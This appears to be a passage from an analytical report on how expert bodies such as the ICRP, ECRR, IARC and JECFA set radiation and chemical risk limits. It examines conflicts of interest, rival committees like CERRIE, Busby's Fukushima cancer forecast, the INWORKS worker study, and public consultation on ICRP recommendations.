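The judgement is stronger because French reviewers reached a similar one. A team at IRSN, the French institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety, examined the first ECRR report in 2005. The ECRR says that IRSN found its concerns about the ICRP's model well founded. According to Mobbs and colleagues, IRSN also concluded that the ICRP's method was the best available and that the ECRR's changes to it were poorly founded and unhelpful. These accounts can both be true, because the ECRR could have identified real problems with the model without proposing good solutions.

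The best reply to the ECRR's argument about averaging is evidence from people with radioactive material inside them. Doctors once injected patients with Thorotrast, a liquid containing particles of radioactive thorium, to make blood vessels show up on X-rays. Many later developed liver cancer or leukaemia. Their risk matches the estimates from the bomb survivors after adjusting for the greater damage that alpha particles do. Studies of miners who breathed radon, and of patients and workers with radium in their bones, give similar results. If averaging the dose caused an error of several hundred times, that error should have appeared in these groups.

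However, all of this evidence comes from materials that emit alpha particles. Strontium-90 emits beta particles, which are lighter and travel further, so the studies test the ECRR's factor for strontium-90 only indirectly.

The agency acknowledged that its own estimates were imprecise. In *An Introduction to the Estimation of Risks*, Mobbs, Watson and colleagues (2009) judged the risk estimates accurate to within a factor of three either way for external radiation and some radioactive substances, and to within a factor of about ten for others. They saw no reason to believe the estimates were wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

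A tenfold uncertainty is still large for a number that ends up in law, and the ICRP's published figures do not show it. According to a later Health Protection Agency report, the ICRP intends its doses for each swallowed or inhaled substance as reference values without uncertainty. Regulators need a single figure to decide whether a site complies, but the ECRR is right to object that a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell whether it rests on studies of people or on a few animal experiments.

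### A committee with both sides on it

In July 2001 Michael Meacher, the British environment minister, set up what became the Committee Examining Radiation Risks of Internal Emitters (CERRIE), which brought the two sides together. According to Nuclear Monitor (2004), its members included representatives of the nuclear and radioactive recycling industries as well as critics of nuclear power. Busby was one of the critics. The committee met from December 2001 and reported in October 2004.

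CERRIE came close to the "adversarial collaboration" that Serwer recommends, and it produced some agreement. COMARE, the standing scientific committee that CERRIE reported to, reprints its conclusions in its *Ninth Report* (2004). All of CERRIE's members agreed that experts had paid too little attention to uncertainty about doses from radiation sources inside the body. The true dose might be two or three times higher or lower than the central estimate where the data were good, and might differ by well over ten times where they were poor. They also agreed that scientists should give their best estimate and state the uncertainty openly, instead of adding hidden safety margins along the way.

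Most members thought the evidence showed no fundamental difference between internal and external radiation, but a minority disagreed. Two members argued that artificial radioactive substances were more dangerous as a class than natural ones, because living things had evolved with the natural ones and adapted to them. Most of the committee rejected this. The members agreed that some newly discovered effects were real, such as damage to cells next to one hit by radiation, but disagreed about whether these effects made the existing risk estimates too low.

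The risk may be higher or lower than previously estimated, though headlines tended to give only one possibility. Resilience's *Nuclear plant radiation may be 10 times previous estimates* (2004) gave the upper end of the range in its title, while Nuclear Engineering International also reported that in some cases the risk might be almost zero.

A few weeks earlier, the minority had published its own *CERRIE Minority Report 2004* (Bramhall, Busby and Dorfman, 2004). Its foreword was by Meacher, who had left the government the year before and was "deeply disappointed" that a separate report was necessary. The Low Level Radiation Campaign, which Bramhall represented, claims in *Minority Report of CERRIE* that current models understate the risk by at least 100 times, and that intimidation by government lawyers kept its dissent out of the main report. The main report's conclusions do record minority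 views on several subjects, including artificial isotopes and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Still, a public committee that seats dissenters should let them write their own section without giving lawyers a veto over it.

COMARE thought CERRIE had worked very well for airing controversial issues, but that "as a mechanism for achieving consensus it did not succeed". It also suggested that a cheaper method might have done as well. That judgement seems too harsh. CERRIE narrowed the dispute from whether the ICRP's doses were uncertain to how uncertain they were, and it led COMARE to ask for a review of tritium. In 2007 that review suggested that the ICRP consider doubling its weighting for tritium. Doubling it would be a real change, though a modest one compared with the ECRR's factor of 10.

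Ireland offers a useful outside opinion because it has no nuclear power stations and has long objected to Sellafield's discharges into the Irish Sea. An Irish minister told parliament that the country's radiation institute had read CERRIE's report and saw no reason to change its assessment of the risk from Sellafield, "for better or worse" (Oireachtas, 2004). He had also asked the institute to examine the minority report.

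### The Fukushima forecast

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan was a harder test of the ECRR's model. On 30 March 2011, less than three weeks after the accident, Busby (2011) forecast the cancers it would cause in *The health outcome of the Fukushima catastrophe*. He assumed that the 3.3 million people within 100 kilometres stayed there for a year and received 17 mSv each. On those assumptions, the ICRP's risk estimate gives 2,838 extra cancers.

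For the ECRR's figure, Busby assumed that a third of the dose was internal and that a third of the internal dose should be weighted by a factor of 300. This raised the average dose from 17 to 575 mSv, nearly all of it from the weighted portion, and the model predicted about 192,000 extra cancers over 50 years. He added about 225,000 among the 7.9 million people living between 100 and 200 kilometres away, for a total of roughly 417,000, compared with about 6,200 using the ICRP's estimate.

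He also made a prediction that people could check sooner. Using the Swedish study, he expected cancers within 100 kilometres to rise by 66% over ten years, or about 103,000 cases. He wrote that the eventual number would be "another test of the two risk models". He deserves credit for publishing a figure that could turn out wrong.

No rise on that scale has appeared, though a two-thirds increase in cancer among three million people would have been obvious to Japanese hospitals. UN News' *Overall cancer risks low in Japan after Fukushima nuclear incident* reported in 2013 that WHO expected no observable increase in cancer for the general population. In 2021, ten years after the accident, UNSCEAR reviewed the evidence again and found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. It thought any future effect was unlikely to be discernible.

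The forecast was wrong partly because Busby assumed doses that were too high. Most people received far less than 17 mSv, and the authorities evacuated the area nearest the plant. Discover's *The Cancer From Fukushima and Hiroshima* cites two Stanford researchers' estimate of 180 extra cancers worldwide, so Busby's 6,200 was itself probably much too high. If people received a tenth of the dose he assumed, his ten-year prediction would fall to a rise of 6 or 7%, which is harder to separate from the effects of an ageing population. The result is therefore strong evidence against the forecast and somewhat weaker evidence against the weighting factors.

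The ECRR does not seem to have learned from it. Its *Assessing Radiation Risk* (2026), written to oppose looser American limits, mentions thyroid cancer in young people after Fukushima but not the 2011 forecast. Doctors found many of those cancers because Japan screened hundreds of thousands of children with sensitive ultrasound, which detects small tumours that might never have caused symptoms.

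More seriously, the ECRR's 2026 statement contradicts itself and the committee's earlier account. On the opening page the ECRR blames faulty radiation laws for more than 5 million cancer deaths since 1950, and a few paragraphs later it blames past releases for more than 500 million. In 2010 it put the figure at about 62 million. It also reported in 2010 that Valentin, after leaving the ICRP, accepted uncertainties of a factor of 100 in some cases. In the 2026 version he accepts a possible error of a factor of up to 1,000. Either the committee failed to check the text or none of its members was in a position to object.

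The ECRR wrote in 2010 that nuclear test veterans "routinely" won tribunal cases with its arguments, and named one example. Such wins are poor evidence that the ECRR is right, because British war-pension law gives claimants the benefit of a reasonable doubt. A veteran can win without proving that the ECRR's factors are correct.

### Challenges to the limits on magnetic fields and radio waves

Critics of ICNIRP, which recommends exposure limits for power lines and phone masts, similarly complain that its members choose one another and consider too little of the evidence. Its most effective challengers, though, have been bodies that already existed. In 2002 IARC classed the magnetic fields around power lines as possibly carcinogenic, mainly because of childhood leukaemia studies that ICNIRP considered too weak to act on. In 2011 IARC put radio waves in the same category.

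IARC doesn't set limits, but it gave governments a second opinion from scientists whom ICNIRP had not picked. The European governments that chose stricter limits only had to decide how cautious to be while the evidence remained unclear, whereas the ECRR had to persuade people that the official science was wrong by a factor of hundreds.

### Whether a rival escapes the faults it criticises

The ECRR says in its 2026 statement that the ICRP is undemocratic and "self-selected", and that governments, the nuclear industry and the military fund it. The first charge applies equally to the ECRR. Its published remit has four points, none of which covers who chooses its members or how they can be removed. In 2010 a committee of five set its agenda, and three of the five also edited its recommendations.

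The ECRR's funders have opinions too. Members of the European Parliament backed its first report, and a Stockholm foundation concerned with radiation risk later supported it. Busby thanked the Swedish environmental group MILKAS for partly funding his submission to Sweden's radiation regulator about a nuclear project. These gifts don't prove that he wrote what his donors wanted, just as the ICRP's grants don't prove that about its members. But a reader who discounts advice paid for by Cameco should also discount advice paid for by campaigners.

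The ECRR also has fewer checks on its mistakes. National regulators and UNSCEAR review the ICRP's work, and the ICRP's members disagreed with one another over limits for decades. Busby wrote or co-wrote 12 of the 22 works that the ECRR lists as evidence in 2026. The ECRR says that journals have rejected one of them more than ten times, and comments that "a child could see the effect". Journals do sometimes reject good papers, and the profession was wrong to dismiss Gofman and Tamplin. But the evidence later moved towards their view, whereas after more than twenty years it has not moved towards a factor of 300.

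Weak legitimacy matters less for the ECRR than it would for the ICRP, because no government has to follow the ECRR and few have copied its numbers. It mostly influences public opinion. A parent near Fukushima who believed its forecast would have had good reason to leave home permanently, and giving up a home and a job is a serious loss if the danger is small.

A rival body could still be useful if neither the ICRP nor its opponents chose its members. A national academy could appoint epidemiologists and statisticians from outside radiation protection, give them the original data, and pay specialists to work through the dose calculations with them. It would also help to ask each side in advance what result would change its mind. CERRIE's members worked together for nearly three years, but its conclusions set out their disagreements without naming a result that would settle them. Seven years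 later Busby offered such a test in Japan, but he had chosen the doses and the method himself.

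## Whether panels with different members reach different numbers

If industry money or professional loyalty influences expert panels, panels with different members should reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The ECRR is a poor test of this because its founders set out to challenge the ICRP. Established scientific bodies are better comparisons, since several have judged the same hazard at about the same time. But two panels can also disagree because they answered different questions or read different studies, so a disagreement is evidence about the members only after those differences are accounted for.

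### The French and American academies on low doses

In 2005 the US National Academies and the French academies of science and medicine each reviewed the health effects of low doses of radiation. The American report, Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation (BEIR) VII, kept the linear no-threshold model. Davidson (2005), in *Radiation*, quotes the committee's chair, the Harvard epidemiologist Richard Monson: "We judged that the most reasonable shape is a line through the origin." The committee also estimated a cancer risk a third higher than the figure American regulators were using.

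Of the two committees, only the French academies challenged LNT, concluding that it overestimates the risk. *The Importance of Hormesis to Public Health*, an article that favours hormesis, says that both committees presumably had access to the same literature and that both recommended more research on hormesis.

Much of the dispute is about how well cells repair damaged DNA. If a fixed share of the damage escapes repair at every dose, the remaining damage and the risk are both proportional to the dose. If repair works better at low doses, the risk falls faster than the dose and may reach zero at a dose above zero. BEIR VII held that repair is incomplete, and the committee found the animal and cell studies that pointed to a threshold "not compelling", as *Hormesis and Its Place in Nonmonotonic Dose–Response Relationships* recounts. *Epidemiology Without Biology*, a critique of the linear no-threshold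 model, argues that the committee had no evidence for incomplete repair. In 2005 nobody could settle the question by counting cancers at a few millisieverts, so each committee had to decide which indirect evidence to trust. Members' training could easily affect that choice.

The influence of industry is harder to see. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, which might make a reader suspicious of the French report, but the United States has more reactors than any other country. Its federal agencies paid for BEIR VII, which reached the conclusion less convenient for the industry. According to *The Radiation Issue in Cardiology*, an article for heart specialists, the American organisers made extensive efforts to avoid conflicts of interest. Those efforts may explain the difference, but so may the members' specialisms or chance, and one pair of committees is too few to tell which.

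According to the same article, UNSCEAR, the ICRP and the official American and British advisers broadly supported LNT, while the American Nuclear Society and the Health Physics Society had doubts about it. Both societies consist largely of people who work with radiation, which suggests that such work inclines people to find the model too cautious, but the ICRP recruits from the same profession and has kept the model.

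### What the records of nuclear workers added

*Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers* (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023) provided much better evidence eighteen years later. It covered 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, as part of the INWORKS project. Each had worked in the industry for at least a year and had worn a badge that recorded radiation from outside the body. The researchers matched the workers to death records and compared people with higher and lower doses who were alike in country, age, sex, year of birth, social class and length of employment. They ignored doses from the most recent ten years because cancers take time to develop. By the end of the study 103,553 workers had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers, which exclude leukaemia.

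The death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. Hardly any worker received a dose near one gray. The average was about 18 milligrays (mGy), which for this kind of radiation is about 18 mSv, and at that dose the rate rises by slightly less than 1%. Radiation would then account for roughly 250 of the 28,089 deaths, or somewhat more if the workers who died had received above-average doses. Detecting such a small increase took a very large study.

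| Workers included | Rise in solid cancer death rate per gray | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52% | 27% to 77% |
| Total dose up to 100 mGy | 112% | 45% to 180% |
| Total dose up to 50 mGy | 138% | 20% to 260% |
| Total dose up to 20 mGy | 130% | −133% to 406% |
| Hired before 1958 | 20% | −7% to 49% |
| Hired in 1958 or later | 122% | 74% to 172% |

These results are hard to reconcile with the view of Wagner and colleagues and other critics that slow doses below 100 mSv do no significant harm. The INWORKS workers received their doses over years, and the rise in risk is distinguishable from zero even among those whose total stayed below 50 mGy. The comparable estimate for men who survived the atomic bombs as adults is 32% per gray. The two intervals overlap, so the workers' risk may not really be higher, but Richardson and colleagues found no sign that it is lower. Their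 findings don't support the ICRP's practice of halving the estimate for low doses.

The critics still have grounds for doubt. Below 20 mGy, the interval is too wide to rule out a threshold. The researchers didn't know who smoked, although the estimate fell only to 46% when they left out lung cancer, and deaths from chronic lung disease, which smoking causes, did not clearly rise with dose. Oddly, workers hired before 1958 show the weakest effect, even though their average dose was about twice that of later recruits. Richardson and colleagues suggest that early badges were less accurate, but they doubt that this fully explains why the rise flattens at the highest doses. Workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, had a risk per gray three to four times lower than the workers in this study.

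INWORKS gives the ECRR some support, because its results also contradict the halving. But even 138% per gray is only about four times the figure for the bomb survivors, and the ECRR needs factors in the hundreds. INWORKS tests those factors only indirectly, because it measured external radiation. Workers whose records suggested radioactive material inside the body had a rise of 21% per gray of external dose, compared with 82% for the rest. If internal doses were hundreds of times more harmful than the ICRP thinks, and if the workers with the most external radiation tended to take in the most material, the contaminated workers should have shown the steeper rise.

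In a follow-up the next year, *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* (2024), Daniels, Bertke and colleagues tested whether the risk among the same workers varies with age or time since exposure. They found no statistically significant variation for any cancer they examined. They also cite an estimate for leukaemia of 268% per gray (interval 113% to 455%), which excludes a type of leukaemia that scientists have not linked to radiation.

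Regulators can read the results in different ways. In *INWORKS*, Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, describes the estimate as slightly higher than the one from the bomb survivors but statistically comparable, and concludes that it supports LNT and calls for no immediate action. A more cautious regulator could have used the same figures to argue for a lower limit without statistical error. The ICRP must choose between these readings in its next general recommendations, which it aims to publish in the early 2030s. Two of the lead researchers, Richardson and Dominique Laurier, already belong to expert bodies that will weigh their study.

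The nuclear companies Orano and EDF partly funded the French data but had no role in the analysis, and the result went against their interests. In 2005 a committee could doubt LNT at 50 or 100 mSv by citing the lack of direct evidence among workers, but a committee that did so today would have to explain the INWORKS results. A panel's membership probably matters most when there is little data.

### Glyphosate

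In March 2015 an IARC working group classed glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. In May 2016 the JMPR, the FAO/WHO committee on pesticides, concluded that it was unlikely to give people cancer through their diet. The two conclusions differ partly because the bodies had to answer different questions. BfR's *WHO/FAO committee (JMPR) re-assesses glyphosate* (2016), a note from a German agency that agreed with the JMPR, contrasts IARC's identification of a hazard with the JMPR's assessment of a risk. A farmer who sprays glyphosate for thirty years takes in far more than a child who eats bread with traces of it, so both findings could be right.

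The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) also disagreed with IARC, even though both addressed the same question. In *Glyphosate*, EFSA concluded that the chemical is "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard", so a difference in questions cannot explain this disagreement.

IARC and the European assessors had partly different evidence on glyphosate. According to *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, a comparison written from the European side, both used the same published studies of people. IARC counted these as limited evidence of cancer, while the European assessors found them too contradictory even for that. For animals, IARC had summaries of the companies' studies in official reports, while the Europeans had the full reports and a larger set of studies. The Europeans noted that increases in tumours were inconsistent between sexes and studies and appeared only at extremely high doses.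 Industry also took part in interpreting the animal studies. *Evaluation of carcinogenic potential of the herbicide glyphosate* (2015), by Greim, Saltmiras, who worked for Monsanto, and colleagues, reviewed 14 rodent studies and found little cause for concern.

A workshop of scientists examined the disagreement over glyphosate and blamed it mainly on how each side read the animal evidence. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* reports that the workshop thought neither the different mandates nor the difference between pure glyphosate and the products farmers buy was a main reason. Researchers can analyse animal results with a pairwise test, which compares one dosed group with the undosed animals, or a trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all the groups. Suppose that four groups of 50 mice receive rising doses, starting from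 zero, and that 0, 1, 2 and 4 mice in the respective groups develop a tumour. The trend is statistically significant, but the difference between the top group and the undosed mice is not.

EFSA and the EPA discarded positive trends because the pairwise results were not significant. Under the EPA's guidelines, a significant result on either test is enough to rule out chance. Requiring both is a decision to depart from the guidelines, and it makes a panel more likely to miss a real effect. A panel can make that decision without any member having a tie to industry.

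The JMPR's chair and co-chair both had ties to the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), which receives industry funding. Neslen (2016) reported in the Guardian article *UN/WHO Panel In Conflict Of Interest Row Over Glyphosate Cancer Risk* that the co-chair, Angelo Moretto, sat on the board of an ILSI institute. The chair, Alan Boobis, was vice-president of ILSI Europe. In 2012 the ILSI group received 500,000 dollars from Monsanto and 528,500 from CropLife International, a trade association for Monsanto and other pesticide makers. Greenpeace's *Industry ties raise questions about UN body assessing glyphosate cancer risk* puts that year's major donations at 2.4 million dollars, so these two made up about 43%.

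WHO would have done better to choose other chairs, but there is no proof that these two changed the finding. EFSA, the European Chemicals Agency and the EPA, under different leadership, also rejected IARC's classification. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because regulators relied heavily on studies from the same companies. The JMPR may also have had material that IARC had not considered, since WHO called the meeting because new studies on three compounds had become available, according to PAHO's *Pesticide residues in food 2016* (2016).

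In a confidential briefing for its governing council, IARC (2016) complained that Monsanto's lawyers had served broad subpoenas on American members of the working group, demanding drafts and emails. A scientist who expects such a subpoena after voting for a cancer classification has a reason to decline the next invitation, so a company could influence who serves on a panel without paying any of its members.

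### Aspartame

On the same day in 2023, after independent reviews, IARC announced that it had classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic" and JECFA announced that it had left the acceptable intake unchanged. The joint release, IARC's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), shows that the panels hardly disagreed about the evidence. IARC found limited evidence, from studies of one type of liver cancer, and according to the release its category can cover human evidence that is "limited, but not convincing". JECFA found the evidence of a link with cancer in humans "not convincing".

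The two bodies therefore reached different conclusions about aspartame almost entirely because their mandates differ. IARC has a category for substances with weak evidence of causing cancer, and it put aspartame there, but JECFA had no reason to lower the acceptable daily intake on weak evidence. That intake allows a 70-kilogram adult 2,800 milligrams a day, the amount in 9 to 14 cans of diet drink.

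JECFA had reviewed aspartame twice before, and it asked whether the new data gave "sufficient reason to change" its existing limit, which put the burden of proof on change. A panel with no earlier limit might have set a lower one from the same studies, although nothing in the release suggests that JECFA's members wanted to.

| Panels compared | Question | Evidence | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
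| French academies and BEIR VII | Same | Probably the same | Opposed on LNT |
| IARC and the JMPR on glyphosate | Different | Partly different | Could both be right |
| IARC and EFSA on glyphosate | Same | Same human studies, more animal reports at EFSA | Opposed |
| IARC and JECFA on aspartame | Different | Broadly similar | Compatible |

### What studies of medical panels add

Individual disputes can't show how often ties to industry change a panel's advice, but medicine has enough panels for researchers to look for a pattern across them. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues combined studies that compared documents with and without conflicts of interest in *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020). They measured the relative risk, which is the chance of a favourable recommendation with financial conflicts divided by the chance without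 them.

| Type of document | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 | 86 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 | 629 |
| All four types, pooled | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 | 1,456 |

The pooled set also includes opinion pieces and review articles. If 50 of every 100 panels without conflicts recommended a drug, a relative risk of 1.26 would mean that 63 of every 100 panels with conflicts did. Only the pooled interval excludes 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers decided to pool the document types after they had planned the review. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* concludes from the interval for guidelines that the influence of conflicts remains uncertain.

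In 15 of the 21 studies, the documents being compared could differ in other ways, such as which drugs they covered. A company might also hire experts who already admire its product, in which case the payment would not have caused the opinion. Undisclosed conflicts could instead make the measured effect too small, because some panels that appear free of conflicts may not be. The same article on trustworthy guidelines cites a 2019 review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts.

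All of this evidence is about drugs and devices. A company gains from a recommendation to buy its drug much as it gains from a loose limit on its chemical, so a similar effect on risk numbers is plausible. The size of the effect could be quite different, because a drug panel often decides whether to recommend one product, while a committee on radiation limits makes a long series of technical choices.

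Professional background may matter as much as money. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review for WHO, cites earlier findings that specialists are more likely to advocate techniques from their own specialty. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study of the question, a comparison of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among the writers were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.92 to 4.77, so chance could explain the difference. Poor reporting also makes the question harder to study. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites an evaluation of 431 guidelines from specialty societies, 67% of which did not report which professions took part.

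### A comparison that would isolate the members

Differences in mandate explain most of the gap over aspartame and some of the gap between IARC and the JMPR over glyphosate. Different rules on evidence and different statistical choices probably explain much of the rest of the glyphosate gap. On low-dose radiation, the panels had similar questions and evidence, so the members' judgement must explain most of the split, though their training may have shaped that judgement more than industry did. The medical studies make it likely that money has some influence, probably a modest one.

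*Reaching beyond the review of research evidence* notes that groups can understand identical evidence differently and that few researchers have studied this. A proper test would give several panels the same question and the same studies, and assign experts to them at random from two pools, one with industry ties and one without. Each panel would then write down a number. This would be difficult because, if the panels gave only a yes or no, researchers would need about 225 panels of each kind to reliably detect an effect as large as the one in the medical studies.

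Asking experts individually would be much cheaper. WHO could send a few hundred toxicologists the file that contractors are preparing for its PFAS review, and ask each to declare any interests and propose a guideline value before any meeting. This would leave out the effects of discussion, such as a forceful chair influencing the group's choice. But it would show whether experts with ties to manufacturers choose higher values than others who have read the same studies, and by how much.

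## Whether openness and public participation make the numbers more acceptable

Who sits on a panel would matter less if everyone affected could read its drafts and get them changed. Buchanan and Keohane ruled out a world electorate for now, so public consultation is the closest the ICRP can realistically come to an election.

An election gives every adult one vote, regardless of expertise, and lets voters remove people who have served them badly. When the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) consults the public, anyone may comment, but the commission decides which arguments to accept, and its members keep their seats whatever it decides. Consultation can, however, alert the ICRP to a technical error such as a miscalculated dose, which a vote can't do. It might therefore produce better limits without giving the public any more power over them.

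### Two rounds on the 2007 recommendations

The ICRP held its first public consultation in the late 1980s, on what became the 1990 recommendations. Consultations became regular from about 1999, once the internet made them practical, and the ICRP now requires one for every report in its journal, *Annals of the ICRP*.

In 2004 the ICRP invited comments on a first draft of its next general recommendations. Over six months, about 200 respondents sent more than 600 pages. The ICRP also consulted on supporting documents about health risks, dose calculation and the meaning of "reasonably achievable". In June 2006 it posted a second version, *Draft Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2006), noted the points where it most wanted guidance, and took comments until 15 September. That round brought another 700 pages. By its own count, the ICRP received more than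 2,000 pages in all, some of them from individual members of the public.

The process ended less openly than it began. On 12 January 2007, ICRP (2007) posted a "substantially revised" text and announced that formal consultation was over. It expected any further changes to be mainly editorial and welcomed editorial comments until the end of February. Two days earlier, the ICRP's chairman had written to the NRC's chairman offering a chance to comment on the same draft. The NRC accepted, praised the ICRP's openness and called it "unfortunate" that there would be no third round, because the new text differed considerably from the one the public had seen. The ICRP may well have read substantive comments from anyone who sent them, but it had invited a regulator to comment on the draft and told everyone else that formal consultation was over.

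The ICRP had a reason to stop, because organisations that base their own rules on the recommendations were pressing it to finish.

The comments seem to have changed the text a good deal. In *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Comments on the 2006 Draft Recommendations*, the NRC called the second draft a "considerable evolution" from the first. Yet the final recommendations, as the NRC later told its commissioners, left the numerical dose limits for workers and the public unchanged since 1990. The unchanged limits don't show that the ICRP ignored the comments, because its estimate of the risk of fatal cancer had hardly changed either. So eight years of discussion mostly affected how to apply the limits.

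In its 2006 comments, the campaign group NIRS objected to the ICRP's advice on releasing slightly radioactive material from control. It complained that the ICRP decides by itself that such risks are trivial and acceptable, and that people are then exposed "without their consent or knowledge". Consultation can't resolve this objection, because inviting people to comment on a risk is different from asking for their consent.

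### Who takes part

IRPA, the federation of national radiation protection societies, had worked with the ICRP to get the early ideas discussed. IRPA's *Consultation on the Next Fundamental ICRP Recommendations* claims that the discussion reached a much wider audience than the usual readers of ICRP reports. The partners it names are IRPA, a radiation protection journal and the Nuclear Energy Agency, so that audience was probably still professional. The ICRP's notices give the number of respondents and pages but not how many respondents came from regulators, companies or campaigners.

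Technical drafts attract comments from specialists. When the ICRP consulted on how to use effective dose properly, which is measured in millisieverts, IRPA collected comments from eight national societies and passed them on. Few people outside the profession would have an opinion on this, and little is lost if they don't comment.

In 2019, a draft on large nuclear accidents drew more than 300 comments, most of them from Japan (Itonaga and Ueda, 2020, *Contents analysis of public comments on the draft revision*). The general recommendations, which affect radiation limits almost everywhere, had attracted about 200 respondents in their first round. People evidently take part after they have lived under the numbers, when it is too late to influence the limits that applied to them.

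The Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC (2019) worried that the draft's principles would allow looser reference levels for more serious accidents. It also wanted the ICRP to keep social and psychological factors out of the decision. Its most pointed objection was that the same people were giving the advice and receiving it, since the task group's chair, Michiaki Kai, sat on Japan's Radiation Council and its vice-chair, Toshimitsu Homma, worked for the country's nuclear regulator.

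CNIC was right about the overlap, though a group writing about Fukushima would have been worse informed without anyone who had worked on the aftermath. CNIC objected to the ICRP's choice of authors. Redrafting a paragraph would not have resolved that objection, and the ICRP consults people about a text after it has chosen who writes it.

The industry commented too. World Nuclear Association's *Consultation response for ICRP’s draft Radiological Protection of People and the Environment* reminded the ICRP that one of its own task groups had called learning from Fukushima a responsibility, "if not the ethical duty", of the profession. CNIC and the association are very unlikely to want the same lessons, and a consultation has no rule for choosing between them, as an election does when it counts votes. The ICRP has to weigh their arguments, and its members' own values will decide which arguments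 about tolerable risk matter most.

Ueda (2020), in *Analysis of Public Comments on the ICRP Revision Draft*, concluded from the 300 comments that radiation protection cannot work after an accident without the active involvement of citizens. Ueda belongs to a citizen science group and probably already held this view. There is still a practical argument for involving citizens, because residents decide what to eat, where to let children play and whether to return, and a level they reject will not guide those choices.

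### The revision now under way

The ICRP began the current revision, like the last one, with a journal paper. It published the main points at issue in December 2021 and called for transparent engagement by stakeholders (Takaku and Ogino, 2024, *OECD/NEA CRPPH Expert Group Report “Initial Views on the Review and Revision*). An expert group of the Nuclear Energy Agency replied with a report. Haruyuki Ogino, who co-wrote the account of that report, now sits on the ICRP committee on applying its advice.

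The profession organised quickly. IRPA (2022) reports that 17 national societies nominated 30 people to a task group on the revision and that 16 societies sent detailed comments on the ICRP's paper. IRPA later asked for practical examples and then, shortly before the ICRP's symposium in Vancouver in November 2022, for views on the priorities. Cantone, writing for the Italian association, welcomed the early consultation and listed stakeholder involvement among the three most important issues for the revision.

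Participants have more influence in early discussion than when they comment on a finished draft, because the ICRP has not yet committed itself. But early discussion also favours people who follow the subject for a living. A resident near a reactor is unlikely to have noticed a journal paper in 2021. She will probably hear of the revision, if at all, when a complete text appears and the main choices are hard to change.

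In 2025 the ICRP reached far more people than it did twenty years ago. Its symposium in Abu Dhabi had 684 delegates from more than 50 countries, and it streamed the sessions live for the first time. Ten free webinars and digital workshops drew several thousand participants from over 100 countries. People have downloaded its memorandum on the essentials of the system of radiological protection more than 11,000 times. This is a lot of work for a body with a handful of paid staff, and it lets a physicist in a country with no ICRP members follow the debate.

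Most of it, though, consists of the ICRP explaining itself. *Fit for purpose*, an article on German contributions to the next recommendations, takes a similar approach. It lists the challenges of dealing with the public, starting with creating awareness and understanding of radiation risks, and only then turns to understanding people's own perceptions and concerns. Experts who start by teaching the public may assume that people who disagree with them haven't understood.

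In an earlier attempt to reach outsiders, one of the ICRP's committees set up a group in 2007 to improve contact with international organisations and with experts from countries that had no members. According to minutes published by IRSN (2010), the French radiation protection institute, the group had not worked well and had stopped, although the committee pursued the task by other means.

### British and French readers of the advice

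Governments can also consult their own citizens. *Response to Comments Received during the Consultation on Proposed HPA Advice* (Cooper, Wellings and Simmonds, 2009) goes through 25 questions from the 2008 British consultation one by one and shows what the Health Protection Agency did with the answers. Most questions drew about 13 responses, and none drew fewer than nine. Nearly all respondents agreed with the ICRP's method of estimating cancer risk.

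One question drew 31 responses. The agency was recommending that the dose constraint for new nuclear power stations fall from 0.3 to 0.15 mSv a year. The constraint caps the dose that any member of the public should receive from that one source. The agency asked whether to extend the lower figure to every new source of radiation. Hospital and dental staff protested strongly. They said nuclear medicine departments might have to admit patients who could otherwise go home after a scan, and dentists who had to pay for extra shielding would put off replacing old X-ray machines, which give patients higher doses.

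The agency dropped the idea of extending the cap. The consultation clearly changed a number, and probably for the better, because the extension could have caused the harm the agency wanted to prevent. But dropping it also left a small risk in place. By the ICRP's estimate of 5% per sievert, someone exposed to 0.3 mSv a year for 70 years has about 5 more chances in 10,000 of dying of cancer than someone exposed to 0.15. Nobody quoted in the report spoke for people living next to a hospital's treatment room, and the agency said it made the change because the opposition was strong.

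Most people who commented on the lower cap for nuclear stations opposed that too, some because it would make new reactors more expensive, but the agency kept the cap and extended it to waste disposal facilities. It also differed from the ICRP, continuing to recommend a limit of 20 mSv for workers in every single year, without averaging over five years, and keeping a way of measuring doses to the eye that the ICRP had advised dropping. One commenter noticed that the draft mistakenly described avoided radiation exposure as a harm, and the agency rewrote the passage.

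France used a standing discussion group instead. IRSN hosted it and Jacques Lochard chaired it. Lochard also sat on the ICRP's Main Commission and chaired its committee on applying the advice. IRSN's *Compte rendu de la réunion du GT-CIPR* (2011) describes the group's December 2010 meeting, where the speakers came from the French nuclear regulator, Lochard's own research centre and IRSN itself.

In December 2009 one member of the group pointed out that the ICRP's 1990 recommendations had aimed to make radiation as safe as the best-managed industrial hazards, yet the risk at the dose limits was about a hundred times the risk at the limits for toxic chemicals. The answers were that ALARA pushes doses well below the limits, and that scientists know more about radiation than about toxic chemicals, so they can accept smaller safety margins. Others could not understand why the ICRP stopped counting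 inherited harm after two generations, and were told that nobody seemed to have found any effect beyond them. The group also heard that the regulator had written to the ICRP to ask how its principles would apply to nuclear waste over very long periods, and what would follow if people lost control of a disposal site.

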